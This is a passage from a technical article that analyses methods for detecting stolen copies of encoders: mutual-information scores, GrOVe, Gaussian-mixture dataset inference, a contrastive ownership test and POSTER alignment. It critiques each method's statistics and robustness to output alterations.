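It is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are statistically independent. It also stays the same under any smooth, invertible relabelling of either quantity. If the thief replaces $y$ with $\phi(y)$, this divides both densities, $\mu(x,y)$ and $\mu_y(y)$, by $|\det J_\phi|$, which cancels in the fraction. So in theory, shuffles, rotations, uneven stretches and tanh have no effect on it.

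This invariance is too broad for detecting copies. If neither encoder ever gives two different images the same embedding, then the victim's embedding determines the image, which determines the suspect's embedding. The exact mutual information is therefore as large as it can be, whether the suspect is a copy or an honest competitor. The definition of a copy had to restrict $\phi$ for the same reason. The score can tell copies from honest competitors only because it is an approximation that also depends on distances.

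The approximation starts from the entropy of each set of embeddings, $H(X)=-\int\mu(x)\log\mu(x)\,dx$, which is the average of minus the log density. Mutual information is then $H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)$. Nobody knows the density of an encoder's embeddings, so Dziedzic and colleagues estimate the entropy from nearest neighbours, with a method that Kozachenko and Leonenko published in 1987:

1. For each of $N$ embeddings with $d$ coordinates, find the distance $R_k$ to the nearest other embedding.
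2. Treat the density as constant inside the ball with that radius. Its volume is $B_dR_k^d$, where $B_d=\pi^{d/2}/\Gamma(1+d/2)$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The ball should hold roughly one part in $N-1$ of the total probability, so the density is about $1/\big((N-1)B_dR_k^d\big)$.
3. Average minus the logarithm of this density over all the embeddings, and add $\gamma\approx0.577$ to correct for random variation in how much probability each ball really holds.

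The result is

$$H=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\big[(N-1)R_k^d\big]+\log B_d+\gamma$$

For the joint entropy, the researchers join the victim's and the suspect's embeddings of each image end to end and repeat the procedure with $2d$ coordinates. They then rescale the mutual information so that a randomly initialised, untrained model scores 0 and the victim compared with itself scores 1:

$$S=\frac{I-I_{\min}}{I_{\max}-I_{\min}}$$

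Substituting the three entropy estimates shows what $S$ depends on. As long as both encoders return $d$ numbers, the constants cancel, and what remains is the average over images of

$$\log\frac{R^v_k\,R^s_k}{(R^{vs}_k)^2}$$

where the superscripts stand for the victim, the suspect and the joined embeddings. A squared distance between joined embeddings is the sum of the two separate squared distances, so $(R^{vs}_k)^2\ge(R^v_k)^2+(R^s_k)^2\ge2R^v_kR^s_k$. The fraction can therefore never exceed one half. It reaches one half when an image has the same nearest neighbour, at the same distance, under both encoders. In practice, then, the score measures whether the two encoders agree about which images are close together.

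### Which alterations the estimate survives

Shuffling or rotating the outputs preserves every distance between them, so the estimate doesn't change. As with the cosine score, centring and normalising remove the effects of an added constant and a uniform scale. Padding also preserves distances, but the formula includes the number of coordinates, so the tester should again delete those that never vary.

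General linear maps are different. They leave the exact mutual information alone but can change which images are neighbours. In the earlier example, multiplying one coordinate by 10 turned the most distant pair of embeddings into the closest, and they remain the closest after centring and normalising. Coordinate-wise functions can do the same. Dziedzic and colleagues tested neither, so their results support robustness only to alterations that keep distances in proportion:

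| Encoder tested | CIFAR10 victim | SVHN victim | ImageNet victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, unaltered | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Copy, shuffled | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Copy, padded with zeros | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Copy, "transformed" | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Two independent encoders | 0.12, 0.63 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.75, 0.81 |

The score hardly changes, but its margin over independent encoders can be very small. Copies of the SVHN victim, including those made with other queries, score between 0.93 and 0.96, while the independent encoders score 0.90. A shuffle can't change the estimate if the tester uses the same images, so the shift from 0.73 to 0.74 probably comes from using a different sample of images. In the appendix, what appears to be the same unaltered copy scores 0.76. That variation is as large as the gap between the padded SVHN copy and the independent encoders.

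Copies made with fewer queries score lower. One copy of the SVHN victim, made with 10,000 queries, had a mutual information score of 0.69, below all three independent encoders in the appendix (0.84 to 0.90). It still reached 72.3% accuracy on house numbers, compared with 75.1% for a copy made with five times as many queries. Its cosine score was 0.52, while no independent encoder exceeded 0.015. So the cosine score is a much better test for an unaltered copy, and a thief who stops querying early can get a copy that falls below the mutual information threshold but loses little accuracy.

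Dziedzic and colleagues think the approximation probably caused the 0.90. Kraskov and colleagues explain one way it goes wrong. The nearest neighbour in the joined space is farther away than the nearest neighbour in either space alone, so the assumption of constant density has to hold over a larger ball. The three entropy estimates then have different errors, which don't cancel when one is subtracted from the others. With 20,000 points in 512 dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is likely to be too far away for the assumption to be accurate.

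Kraskov and colleagues address this by using the same distance in every space. For each point, they find the distance to its nearest neighbour in the joined space, then count how many points lie within that distance in each separate space. In their simulations the estimate was zero on average for statistically independent variables, although they had no proof that it always would be. This might give a less biased score, but it would not solve the deeper problem that two honest encoders that embed the same photographs are not statistically independent. Both may well put near-identical pictures close together, and a neighbour-based estimator will detect that.

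### Training a classifier to recognise copies

A tester can learn a similarity measure from examples instead of choosing a formula. Waheed, Duddu and Asokan (2024) did this in *GROVE* for graph neural networks, which compute an embedding for each node of a graph from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. They first tried Euclidean distances between the victim's and the suspect's embeddings, but those for copies and independent encoders overlapped too much. Their method, GrOVe, replaces the distance with a small neural network.

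The tester first trains a few copies of the victim and a few independent encoders, using several architectures. All of them, and the victim, then embed the nodes of a test graph. For each node, the tester computes the squared difference in every coordinate between the victim's embedding $h$ and the other model's embedding $h'$:

$$\big((h_1-h'_1)^2,\dots,(h_n-h'_n)^2\big)$$

The network learns to label these vectors "similar" when they come from a copy and "not similar" when they come from an independent encoder. Each node provides one training example, so a single pair of models yields hundreds or thousands. To test a suspect, the tester runs the network on every node and declares the suspect a copy if more than half are labeled similar. The threshold made little difference, because the share labeled similar was typically about 90% for copies and 10% for independent encoders.

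The original experiments were demanding in that the independent encoders had the same training data as the victim, whereas Dziedzic and colleagues used independent encoders with different training data. For each victim, Waheed and colleagues tested 45 new models and repeated every experiment five times. Across six datasets, GrOVe missed no copies. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of independent encoders on Amazon (a network of products bought together), 2.2% on ACM (a network of research papers), 0.2% on PubMed and none on the other three.

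GrOVe also caught every copy that the researchers had trained further on new data, and every copy of a copy. Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, made copies harder to catch. The basic version began to miss copies on most datasets once 20 to 30% of the weights were zero. Adding pruned copies to the training examples fixed this for pruning of up to 40%, beyond which the copies lost more than five points of accuracy. The stronger version also made fewer false accusations, at most 1.4% on any dataset.

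Waheed and colleagues recognised that a thief could apply a linear map to the copy's outputs, but they did not test it. They instead assume a trusted verifier who receives the suspect model, confirms that it is the one in use and checks it for unusual layers. That check would catch a separate shuffling step at the end of the model, but not a shuffle folded into the last layer's weights, as described earlier. Folding works even if the layer ends by applying a function such as tanh to each number separately. The paper's reviewers raised the related concern that the researchers had not tried an attacker who trains the copy specifically to evade GrOVe.

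Shuffling can change GrOVe's results because GrOVe compares the two embeddings coordinate by coordinate, though Nandakumar and Chakrabarti later found that this happened less often than one would expect from such a comparison. They also point out a more basic limitation. GrOVe subtracts one embedding from the other, which requires them to be the same length, so it cannot be applied without modification to a copy that returns longer or shorter embeddings than the victim.

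## Dataset inference: using the owner's training data as evidence

GrOVe and the cosine score both compare the suspect's embeddings with the victim's, so a thief can interfere with these tests by moving or adding coordinates. Dataset inference uses embeddings from the suspect only. The tester computes them for the owner's private training data and for fresh data of the same kind, then compares the two sets.

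The method relies on overfitting. An encoder fits its training images slightly better than new images of the same kind. The difference is tiny for a single image but measurable over thousands. A stolen copy can inherit this difference even if the thief never queried the victim encoder with the owner's training images, because the copy imitates the victim's whole mapping from images to embeddings, including its flaws. An encoder trained on other data, without the victim's outputs, should show no such difference.

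### Why the version for classifiers does not carry over

Maini and colleagues introduced dataset inference for classifiers in 2021. A classifier divides possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and its training examples tend to lie farther from the boundaries than new examples do. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a tester can measure this through queries alone. The tester adds noise to an image in a random direction, in small steps, until the label changes. The number of steps approximates the distance to the boundary, and the tester repeats this in several directions to get a list of distances for each image. The owner has already trained a small regression model to distinguish private training images from public ones using distances measured on the owner's classifier. The tester applies this model to the suspect's distances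 and declares theft if private images score significantly higher than public ones. Ten private images can be enough, although measuring 100 takes up to 30,000 queries.

An encoder returns no labels, so it has no decision boundaries to measure. Simpler substitutes, such as comparing the training loss on private and fresh images, give too weak a signal, partly because contrastive training uses many random variants of each image, which leaves less overfitting to detect. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore examined the overall distribution of the embeddings.

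### The test for encoders

Their test has four steps:

1. Split the owner's training images into two parts, one for fitting and one for comparison.
2. Embed the fitting part with the suspect encoder and fit a Gaussian mixture to the embeddings.
3. Embed the comparison part and a set of fresh images with the same encoder, and compute the log-likelihood of each embedding under the mixture.
4. Average the log-likelihoods over each set, and run a one-sided t-test of whether the owner's images have the higher average.

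A Gaussian mixture describes a cloud of points as a sum of $K$ bell-shaped clusters:

$$p(e)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(e;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of the points in cluster $k$, $\mu_k$ is the cluster's centre, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ gives its width in each direction. The log-likelihood of an embedding, $\log p(e)$, is high where embeddings are dense. If the suspect derives from the owner's data, its embeddings of the comparison images should resemble its embeddings of the fitting images more than its embeddings of the fresh images do. The fitting and comparison images must be separate because the mixture overfits too, and would give the fitting images a high likelihood under any encoder, stolen or not.

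For victims trained on CIFAR10 and SVHN, the researchers used 10 clusters with full covariance matrices and fitted them on half the training set. For ImageNet, they used 50 clusters with diagonal covariance matrices, which give each cluster a separate width for each coordinate but no correlations between coordinates. They used 100,000 ImageNet images for fitting and another 100,000 for comparison. They chose the settings by trying them on the victim and on an untrained model.

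The researchers justify the diagonal matrices mainly by speed, but full matrices would also have been hard to use with these settings. With 50 clusters and 100,000 images, the average cluster has 2,000 embeddings, each with 2,048 coordinates. A full covariance matrix estimated from fewer points than coordinates has a determinant of zero, so the density is undefined. A tester who wanted full matrices would need fewer clusters or more images.

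### Why altering the outputs changes little

The tester fits the mixture to whatever the suspect returns, so the mixture adapts to the alteration. Suppose that the thief applies an invertible affine map, $e'=Ae+b$. Take the mixture for the unaltered embeddings, move each centre to $A\mu_k+b$ and change each covariance matrix to $A\Sigma_kA^\top$. The exponent of a Gaussian depends on the distance from the centre, measured in units of the cluster's width, and this distance stays the same:

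$$(Ae-A\mu_k)^\top(A\Sigma_kA^\top)^{-1}(Ae-A\mu_k)=(e-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(e-\mu_k)$$

The constant $b$ has already cancelled. The only other change is in the factor that makes each Gaussian's total probability equal 1, which involves $\det(A\Sigma_kA^\top)=(\det A)^2\det\Sigma_k$. The result is

$$\log p'(Ae+b)=\log p(e)-\log|\det A|$$

Every log-likelihood shifts by the same amount, so the difference between the two averages and the spread within each set stay the same, and the t-test gives the same p-value. The same correspondence holds for every possible mixture, so the best fit before the alteration corresponds to the best fit after it. In practice, fitting starts from a random guess and can end at a different solution each time, so the results agree only approximately.

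The copy can also return a different number of coordinates than the victim does. If the thief has added padding, the tester can delete it, as before. If the thief has projected the embeddings to more dimensions, they still lie in a space with the original number of dimensions, and the tester can work within that space.

The guarantee does not extend to curved maps such as tanh. For these, the shift is $\log|\det J_\phi(e)|$, which varies between embeddings and so can widen or narrow the gap between the two sets.

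The diagonal covariance matrices used in the ImageNet tests cause a more practical problem. Shuffling or rescaling individual coordinates keeps a diagonal matrix diagonal, but a rotation generally does not. For example, a two-dimensional cluster centred at zero might have a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The point $(1,0)$ is then one standard deviation from the centre and $(0,1)$ is ten, so their log-likelihoods differ by 49.5. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates have a variance of 0.505, and a diagonal matrix cannot represent the strong correlation between them. The refitted cluster therefore gives the two points exactly the same likelihood. Using many clusters can recover some of the lost shape, but a rotation, which Dziedzic and colleagues did not test, could still hide a copy of the ImageNet encoder.

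The guarantee can also fail because the researchers divide every embedding by its length before fitting. This is harmless if the thief has only rotated the embeddings or scaled them uniformly. But adding a constant vector or stretching the space unevenly changes each embedding's length by a different factor, so after the division the overall map is no longer affine. For ImageNet, the researchers first subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which removes added constants and changes of scale if done separately for each coordinate. They do not mention this step for CIFAR10 and SVHN.

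A tester could avoid the problem by whitening the embeddings, which means transforming them to have variance 1 in every direction. This reduces any invertible affine map to a rotation, which affects neither the lengths nor a mixture with full covariance matrices. The paper does not examine whether the signal of overfitting would remain as strong after whitening.

### Results on altered and unaltered copies

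The table gives the p-values that Dziedzic and colleagues report, each averaged over three trials. The thief made every copy in the table by querying with CIFAR10 images.

| Encoder tested | CIFAR10 victim | SVHN victim | ImageNet victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim itself | $5.61\times10^{-82}$ | $2.75\times10^{-125}$ | $6.23\times10^{-14}$ |
| Copy, unaltered | $8.73\times10^{-7}$ | $2.38\times10^{-4}$ | $1.47\times10^{-4}$ |
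| Copy, shuffled | $1.72\times10^{-6}$ | $7.32\times10^{-4}$ | $6.72\times10^{-4}$ |
| Copy, padded with zeros | $3.44\times10^{-6}$ | $2.51\times10^{-3}$ | $2.31\times10^{-3}$ |
| Copy, "transformed" | $6.81\times10^{-7}$ | $6.45\times10^{-3}$ | $8.45\times10^{-3}$ |
| Two independent encoders | 0.367, 0.296 | 0.621, 0.482 | 0.0753, 0.542 |

All the copies fall below the 0.05 threshold, and all the independent encoders are above it. Neither similarity score separates the two groups as well.

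The exact size of these p-values means little. For the ImageNet copy, the p-value rises by a factor of 57 between the first row for copies and the last, but much of that rise probably reflects the random start of the fit or the choice of images, not a gradual loss of evidence. The derivation implies that a shuffle should not affect the result, and neither should scaling or an added constant, given how the researchers prepare ImageNet embeddings. The paper's appendix supports this reading, because it gives a p-value of $1.19\times10^{-17}$ instead of $2.38\times10^{-4}$ for what appears to be the same unaltered copy of the SVHN victim.

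### How copies escape

The test works best on good copies. These are the p-values for copies of the ImageNet encoder made with CIFAR10 images:

| Queries | p-value |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0888 |
| 5,000 | 0.0712 |
| 7,000 | 0.823 |
| 8,000 | 0.414 |
| 9,000 | 0.00341 |
| 10,000 | $8.51\times10^{-21}$ |
| 30,000 | 0.0923 |
| 40,000 | 0.0732 |
| 50,000 | $1.47\times10^{-4}$ |

More queries don't always produce stronger evidence. The copies made with 9,000 and 10,000 queries fail the test, while those made with 30,000 and 40,000 pass. The value at 10,000 is lower than the victim's, which is hard to believe for a copy and may be a misprint. When the thief uses STL10 photographs instead, the copies pass at every query count up to 50,000 and fail only at 100,000.

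Dataset inference can miss copies that are still useful. A copy of the SVHN victim made with 8,000 CIFAR10 queries escaped detection with a p-value of 0.0987, yet reached 72.6% accuracy on house numbers, against 80.5% for the victim. The owner could detect this copy from its cosine score of 0.47, but not if the thief shuffled its outputs.

Further training also removes the evidence. The researchers continued to train a copy of the SVHN victim on 50,000 CIFAR10 images, with ordinary contrastive learning and no further use of the victim. The p-value was $5.28\times10^{-12}$ after 5 passes and $8.73\times10^{-6}$ after 10. After 25 passes it was 0.681, and it stayed well above 0.05 after 50 and 100. The 25 passes that were enough to hide this copy's origin are a quarter of the 100 that the researchers used to train their copies.

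Szyller and colleagues found a similar way to evade the classifier version. They trained a classifier directly on the owner's data using adversarial training, which replaces each training image with one altered to cause a misclassification. This smooths the decision boundaries. On CIFAR10, the p-value rose to 0.15, while accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. Nobody knows how well this would work against the encoder test, but any training that reduces overfitting weakens the signal that both versions rely on.

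### The fresh data must match the training data

The t-test detects any systematic difference between the owner's images and the fresh ones, whatever its cause. If the owner trained on photographs from one year and took the fresh set from the next, almost any encoder would embed the two sets a little differently. The comparison images would then have embeddings closer to those of the fitting images than the fresh photographs would, and the tester would wrongly accuse an independent encoder.

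Large samples make this worse. With 50,000 images on each side, the standard error of the difference between the averages is $\sqrt{2/50{,}000}\approx0.006$ standard deviations of a single log-likelihood, so a difference of about 0.01 standard deviations is enough for a p-value of 0.05. Real overfitting also produces only a small difference, so the tester cannot ignore small differences.

Dziedzic and colleagues knew about this problem. SVHN's standard training and test sets follow different distributions, so they merged the two, trained the victim on a random 80% and kept the rest as fresh data. In the protocol they recommend, a trusted arbitrator merges and splits the data in this way, then uses all of the held-out images and an equal number of training images. The split has to happen before training, because images the encoder has already trained on cannot serve as held-out data. The researchers'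 ImageNet victim was a published model, so they could not have re-split its data.

The data must also stay private. A tester with only a customer account would have to send the suspect's operator tens of thousands of the owner's training images. Szyller and colleagues raise this concern for the much smaller classifier test and point out that companies in healthcare or insurance may have no legal right to disclose their training data. Cryptographic methods can hide the queries from the operator, but they require the operator to install new software. An arbitrator with direct access to the suspect encoder would not need to send the images to the operator.

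### How often would it accuse an independent encoder?

In principle, a random split gives strong protection against false positives. If the maker of an encoder used neither the owner's training images nor the held-out ones, the two sets differ only by chance. Their log-likelihoods then follow the same distribution, and a threshold of 0.05 produces about one false positive in twenty. This holds even if the maker used very similar images, as long as they were not the owner's.

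The protection doesn't extend to an encoder that somebody trained from scratch on the owner's images without using the victim encoder. Such an encoder overfits to the same images and should test positive. If the owner alleges that the victim encoder was copied, this result is a false positive, because the tested encoder is independent in the wider sense defined earlier. An owner who trained on public data, such as ImageNet, therefore cannot use dataset inference to tell a thief from a competitor who trained on the same data.

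The published tests give little information about the false positive rate. Dziedzic and colleagues tried two or three independent encoders for each victim, each trained on a different dataset from the victim's, such as CIFAR100 for the CIFAR10 victim. The lowest p-value, 0.0753, was not far from the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that the test could wrongly flag an independent encoder.

For classifiers, several groups have found false positives in the case missing here, an independent model trained on different data from the same source. Szyller and colleagues point out that the supposedly independent classifier in the original experiments was trained on the public test set, which also served as the comparison data. It therefore overfitted to the public images, which biased the result against an accusation. To remove this bias, they split the CIFAR10 training set into halves of 25,000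 images, trained a victim on one and an independent classifier on the other, and kept the test set for comparison. With ten private images, the p-value was about $10^{-18}$ for the victim and $10^{-8}$ for the independent classifier. On CIFAR100, the independent classifier's p-value was about 0.01. Using more private images strengthened the false accusation, and neither a larger regression model nor more training data for it solved the problem.

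In *MOVE*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) obtained similar results with different architectures. They trained two kinds of network on disjoint halves of CIFAR10 and tested each as a suspected copy of the other. They also tested a third model trained on noisy images. All three comparisons gave false positives, with p-values between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-4}$. They conclude that different models learn similar features when their training data are similar. In *Holmes* (2025), dataset inference also misjudged every case when the classifiers were fine-tuned from models pretrained on ImageNet.

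Szyller and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. In their simplified model, a linear classifier learns from $m$ examples, each with $D$ coordinates of pure noise. The tester reveals $k$ private examples and declares theft when the average margin on them exceeds the average on public examples by a fixed threshold, set halfway between the expected values for a stolen and an independent model. The probability of a false positive is then

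$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $D=10$ and $m=50{,}000$, it is 49% for ten private examples and still 31% for 10,000. More noise coordinates would lower it, but they prove that, under their assumptions, a classifier with many of them cannot be accurate.

This theory fits the experiments less well than it seems to. The false positives in the formula come from using a fixed threshold that doesn't account for the noise in an average over ten examples. A t-test accounts for this noise and would keep false positives near 5%, although in this model it would also miss nearly every stolen classifier. A second theorem, for deep networks, bounds the difference in expected margins between two networks trained on the same distribution. That would make a copy and an independent model hard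 to tell apart, but the test might then label both as independent rather than stolen.

The experimental p-value of $10^{-8}$ remains puzzling. The independent classifier had seen neither the owner's half nor the test images, so if both came from the same distribution, its outputs should not separate them so clearly. CIFAR10's standard training and test sets may differ slightly, and the regression model may detect the difference. Alternatively, the verification may have reused images from the regression model's own training. A difference between the standard sets could also affect the encoder test, unless the owner re-splits the data at random. Reused images could not, because the encoder test compares only images that were not used to fit the mixture.

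Szyller and colleagues thank Maini and colleagues for feedback on the critique, but Maini's group does not appear to have published a reply. *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states that the encoder version also has a high false positive rate when the independent encoder's training data have a similar distribution to the owner's. For this, it cites earlier work on hiding watermarks in a model's explanations and gives no figures. The statement may only extend the classifier results to encoders, and an earlier direct test had suggested the opposite.

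### A retest on contrastive encoders

Xie, Song and colleagues ran this test in *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025), which introduced a rival method. They split the CIFAR10 training set in half and treated one half as the owner's data. They trained ten kinds of encoder, combining five training methods with several architectures, on each of four datasets: the owner's half, all of CIFAR10, the other half, and SVHN. A correct test should flag the encoders trained on the first two datasets and clear the rest. They also tried ten published encoders trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet as the owner's data. EncoderMI, the third method in the table, was designed to detect whether an encoder's training data included a particular image, so they adapted it to whole datasets.

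| Method | CIFAR10, users of the owner's half flagged | CIFAR10, others cleared | ImageNet encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziedzic and colleagues | 20% | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| EncoderMI, adapted | 80% | 20% | 2 of 10 |
| Xie and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 10 of 10 |

The Gaussian-mixture test flagged none of the ten encoders trained on the other half of CIFAR10, whose p-values ranged from 0.27 to 0.75. This agrees with the argument from random splitting and contradicts the statement in *ArmSSL*. But the test also missed 16 of the 20 encoders trained on the owner's images. Those encoders had learned from the images directly, so they should have carried a stronger trace of them than a copy would.

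Both figures come from p-values averaged over three trials, so the test is stricter than its 0.05 threshold suggests. If an independent encoder's three p-values were independent of one another and spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average would fall below 0.05 only about once in 1,800 cases, compared with once in 20 for a single p-value. For a stolen encoder, one trial with a p-value of 0.2 lifts the average above 0.05 however low the other two are. Averaging may explain some of the misses, but probably not most of them, since 12 of the 16 averages were above 0.7.

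The two papers' results differ most clearly on ImageNet. Dziedzic and colleagues report a p-value of $6.23\times10^{-14}$ for a published encoder trained with SimSiam. Xie and colleagues report 0.56 for an encoder with the same architecture and training method but from a different source. Different mixture settings could explain the gap, because Dziedzic and colleagues tuned theirs for each victim. An owner who had to choose these settings in a dispute would have trouble defending either result.

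The rival method uses two properties of contrastive training. An encoder gives more similar embeddings to two random crops of an image if that image was in its training set. The similarity between two different images also changes less from crop to crop if both were in the training set. Xie and colleagues take two large and six small crops of each image, then compute the cosines between crops of the same image and how much the cosine between each pair of images changes from crop to crop. They call the difference in these quantities between the owner's images and fresh ones the contrastive relationship gap.

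They then compute the same gap for a "shadow" encoder, which they train without the owner's data, and use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the suspect's gap is larger. The shadow encoder partly protects against a mismatch between the owner's images and the fresh ones, because a mismatch should affect both encoders. The test needs only 0.1% of the ImageNet training set and takes 293 seconds, compared with 10,014 seconds for the Gaussian-mixture test.

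The perfect scores are less convincing because the method depends on an adjustable constant, $a$. Before the t-test, the researchers multiply every positive difference by $a$, which they set to 10,000 for CIFAR10, 0.1 for a ten-class subset of ImageNet and 1 for ImageNet itself. They acknowledge that the choice affects the results and that owners must pick a value to suit their own case. An owner could try several values until one supported an accusation, so a fair procedure would have to fix $a$ before anyone examined the suspect encoder. The results for the ten-class subset add little support because the appendix prints the same p-values for it as for CIFAR10.

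Xie and colleagues did not test output alterations. The gap depends only on cosines between the suspect's own embeddings, so alterations that preserve those cosines don't change it. Stretching the embeddings more in some directions than others could change the verdict, and so could adding the same vector to every embedding, unless the tester centred them first. The method also performs poorly on masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images rather than by contrasting images.

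The main limitation of dataset inference for detecting theft is that it identifies users of a dataset, who may not have stolen the encoder. Jiang and colleagues call it unsuitable for proving ownership of an encoder, because the gap appears in every encoder trained on the protected images. The same objection applies to Dziedzic and colleagues' test whenever others have lawful access to the data. It is also unclear whether a stolen copy would show the gap. A thief can buy one embedding for a query image and use it as the training target for many variants of that image. This trains the copy to give variants of the query images similar embeddings, and the query images need not include any of the owner's training images.

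## Aligning two sets of embeddings before comparing them

Dataset inference avoids the coordinate problem by never comparing the suspect encoder with the victim. A tester can instead compare them after undoing the thief's alteration. They send the same inputs to both encoders, use the paired outputs to estimate the alteration, reverse it, and measure the remaining distance between the two sets of embeddings. For a copy, this distance should be about the size of the copying error. It should be larger for an independent encoder, because no simple map turns its embeddings into the victim's. The tester needs only a customer account, not private training data.

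### POSTER step by step

Zhang and colleagues published a method of this kind in October 2025. They call it POSTER, for point cloud similarity-based verification. It assumes that the thief has rotated, scaled and translated the copy's outputs. Let $p_i$ be the suspect's embedding of input $i$ and $q_i$ the victim's. For $N$ inputs, the tester looks for the scale $\alpha$, rotation $R$ and translation $d$ that minimise

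$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\alpha Rp_i+d-q_i\|^2$$

The order in which the thief applied the three operations doesn't matter, since a different order only changes the value of $d$.

The scale comes from a geometric shortcut. The victim's embeddings have length 1, so they lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and a good copy's embeddings lie on or near the same sphere. After the alteration they lie on a sphere with an unknown centre $c$ and a radius $r$ equal to the thief's scaling factor. Expanding $\|p_i-c\|^2=r^2$ gives

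$$2p_i^{\top}c+(r^2-c^{\top}c)=\|p_i\|^2$$

which is linear in $c$ and in the single number $r^2-c^{\top}c$. Each input supplies one equation, least squares solves them together, and $\alpha=1/r$.

Next, the tester subtracts each set's average embedding and puts the results in the rows of two matrices, $P$ for the suspect and $Q$ for the victim. The singular value decomposition $P^{\top}Q=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ splits their product into two rotations, $U$ and $V$, and a diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ with no negative entries. The best rotation is then $R=VU^{\top}$. To see why, note that rotating vectors doesn't change their lengths, so the squared distance depends on $R$ only through the inner products

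$$\sum_i q_i^{\top}Rp_i=\mathrm{tr}(RP^{\top}Q)=\mathrm{tr}(V^{\top}RU\,\Sigma)$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are now the centred embeddings. The matrix $V^{\top}RU$ is itself a rotation, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace is largest when it is the identity. Statisticians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The translation follows as the victim's average embedding minus the rotated average of the suspect. Zhang and colleagues' formula for it omits $\alpha$, so it is correct only if the tester has already divided the suspect's embeddings by $r$.

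The residual $s$ is the mean squared distance that remains. Zhang and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold for it, because a suitable value would differ between encoders. They compare the aligned suspect with three reference models as well, which gives three more distances with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and compute

$$t=\frac{\mu-s}{\sigma/\sqrt3}$$

A large positive $t$ means the suspect is much closer to the victim than to the reference models. The suspect is declared stolen when the p-value is at most 0.001.

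### Measured distances

The victims were two face encoders whose embeddings have 128 coordinates and an OpenAI text encoder whose embeddings have 1,536. The thief altered its outputs with a random mixture of rotation, scaling and translation. The table gives the mean squared distances from the victim's outputs for 5,000 inputs and the resulting $t$.

| Victim and test data | Copy, unaltered | Copy, altered | Altered, then aligned | $t$ after alteration |
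|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, faces | 0.29 | 329.24 | 0.29 | 32.06 |
| Inception-ResNet, faces | 0.26 | 25.65 | 0.25 | 39.22 |
| OpenAI, Enron Spam | 0.04 | 25.36 | 0.03 | 37.42 |
| OpenAI, SST2 | 0.03 | 25.38 | 0.02 | 24.41 |
| OpenAI, MIND | 0.02 | 25.26 | 0.02 | 192.83 |
| OpenAI, AG News | 0.03 | 25.18 | 0.02 | 51.72 |

Alignment removes almost all of the alteration. Some aligned distances are slightly below those of the unaltered copy because the fitted rotation also removes a little of the copying error. The values of $t$ are close to those for unaltered copies, as expected. The distances of about 25 for the text encoder are too small for translations drawn from the range that Zhang and colleagues describe, so this experiment probably used shorter ones. This hardly matters, because subtracting the averages removes a translation of any length.

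The p-values are less impressive than the distances. With three reference models, the test has two degrees of freedom, so the two-sided p-value is $1-|t|/\sqrt{t^2+2}$. A p-value of 0.001 requires a $t$ of about 31.6. The SST2 copy's $t$ of 24.41 gives 0.0017, which Zhang and colleagues report as 1e-3 and count as a success. A one-sided test would halve the p-value and bring it below the threshold. It would also be more appropriate, because a two-sided test can flag a suspect for being unusually far from the victim.

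### Why small samples fail

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with fewer inputs. These are the values of $t$ for one face encoder and one set of texts, both after the mixed alteration:

| Inputs | MobileNet, 128 coordinates | AG News, 1,536 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −11.08 | −2.54 |
| 200 | 17.20 | −1.45 |
| 500 | 29.43 | −0.57 |
| 1,000 | 34.86 | 1.24 |
| 2,000 | 33.06 | 49.54 |
| 5,000 | 32.06 | 51.72 |

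They attribute the improvement to greater statistical significance, but the number of inputs needed to fit a sphere explains the jumps more simply. A sphere in $n$ dimensions has $n+1$ unknowns, so the fit needs at least 129 inputs for the face encoder and 1,537 for the text encoder. With fewer, infinitely many spheres pass through all the points, so the tester rescales the copy by an essentially arbitrary factor and can leave it farther from the victim than the reference models are. The three example vectors $(3,4,0)$, $(0,4,3)$ and $(4,0,3)$ would have this problem too, because they give three equations for four unknowns.

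Once the rotation is known, a tester can minimise the squared distance by setting the scale to the sum of the entries of $\Sigma$ divided by the sum of the squared entries of $P$. This works for any number of inputs, and the embeddings don't have to lie on the unit sphere.

Small samples would still mislead the tester, though in the opposite direction. In a space with many dimensions, a few unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so a rotation can map any such set almost exactly onto any other. Even with 5,000 inputs and 1,536 coordinates, the best rotation between two unrelated sets of random unit vectors raises the average cosine from 0 to about 0.45 and cuts the mean squared distance from 2 to about 1.1. With 128 coordinates, the cosine rises only to about 0.14. Fitting the alignment on some inputs and measuring the distance on others would fix this problem, but POSTER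 doesn't do so.

### A comparison that favours a guilty verdict

The t-test makes this worse because, according to their formulas, Zhang and colleagues fit the alignment to the victim and reuse it unchanged for the three reference models. The rotation is therefore chosen to reduce the suspect's distance from the victim, but not its distances from the reference models.

Suppose the tester used three independently trained encoders as references, as Zhang and colleagues allow. Their coordinates would have no fixed relation to the victim's, so their distances from the victim could all be close to 2, say 1.99, 2.00 and 2.01. An innocent suspect as unrelated to the victim as random vectors would have a distance of 1.1 after alignment. The test would then give a $t$ of about 156 and a p-value of about 0.00004, and the tester would declare the suspect a copy.

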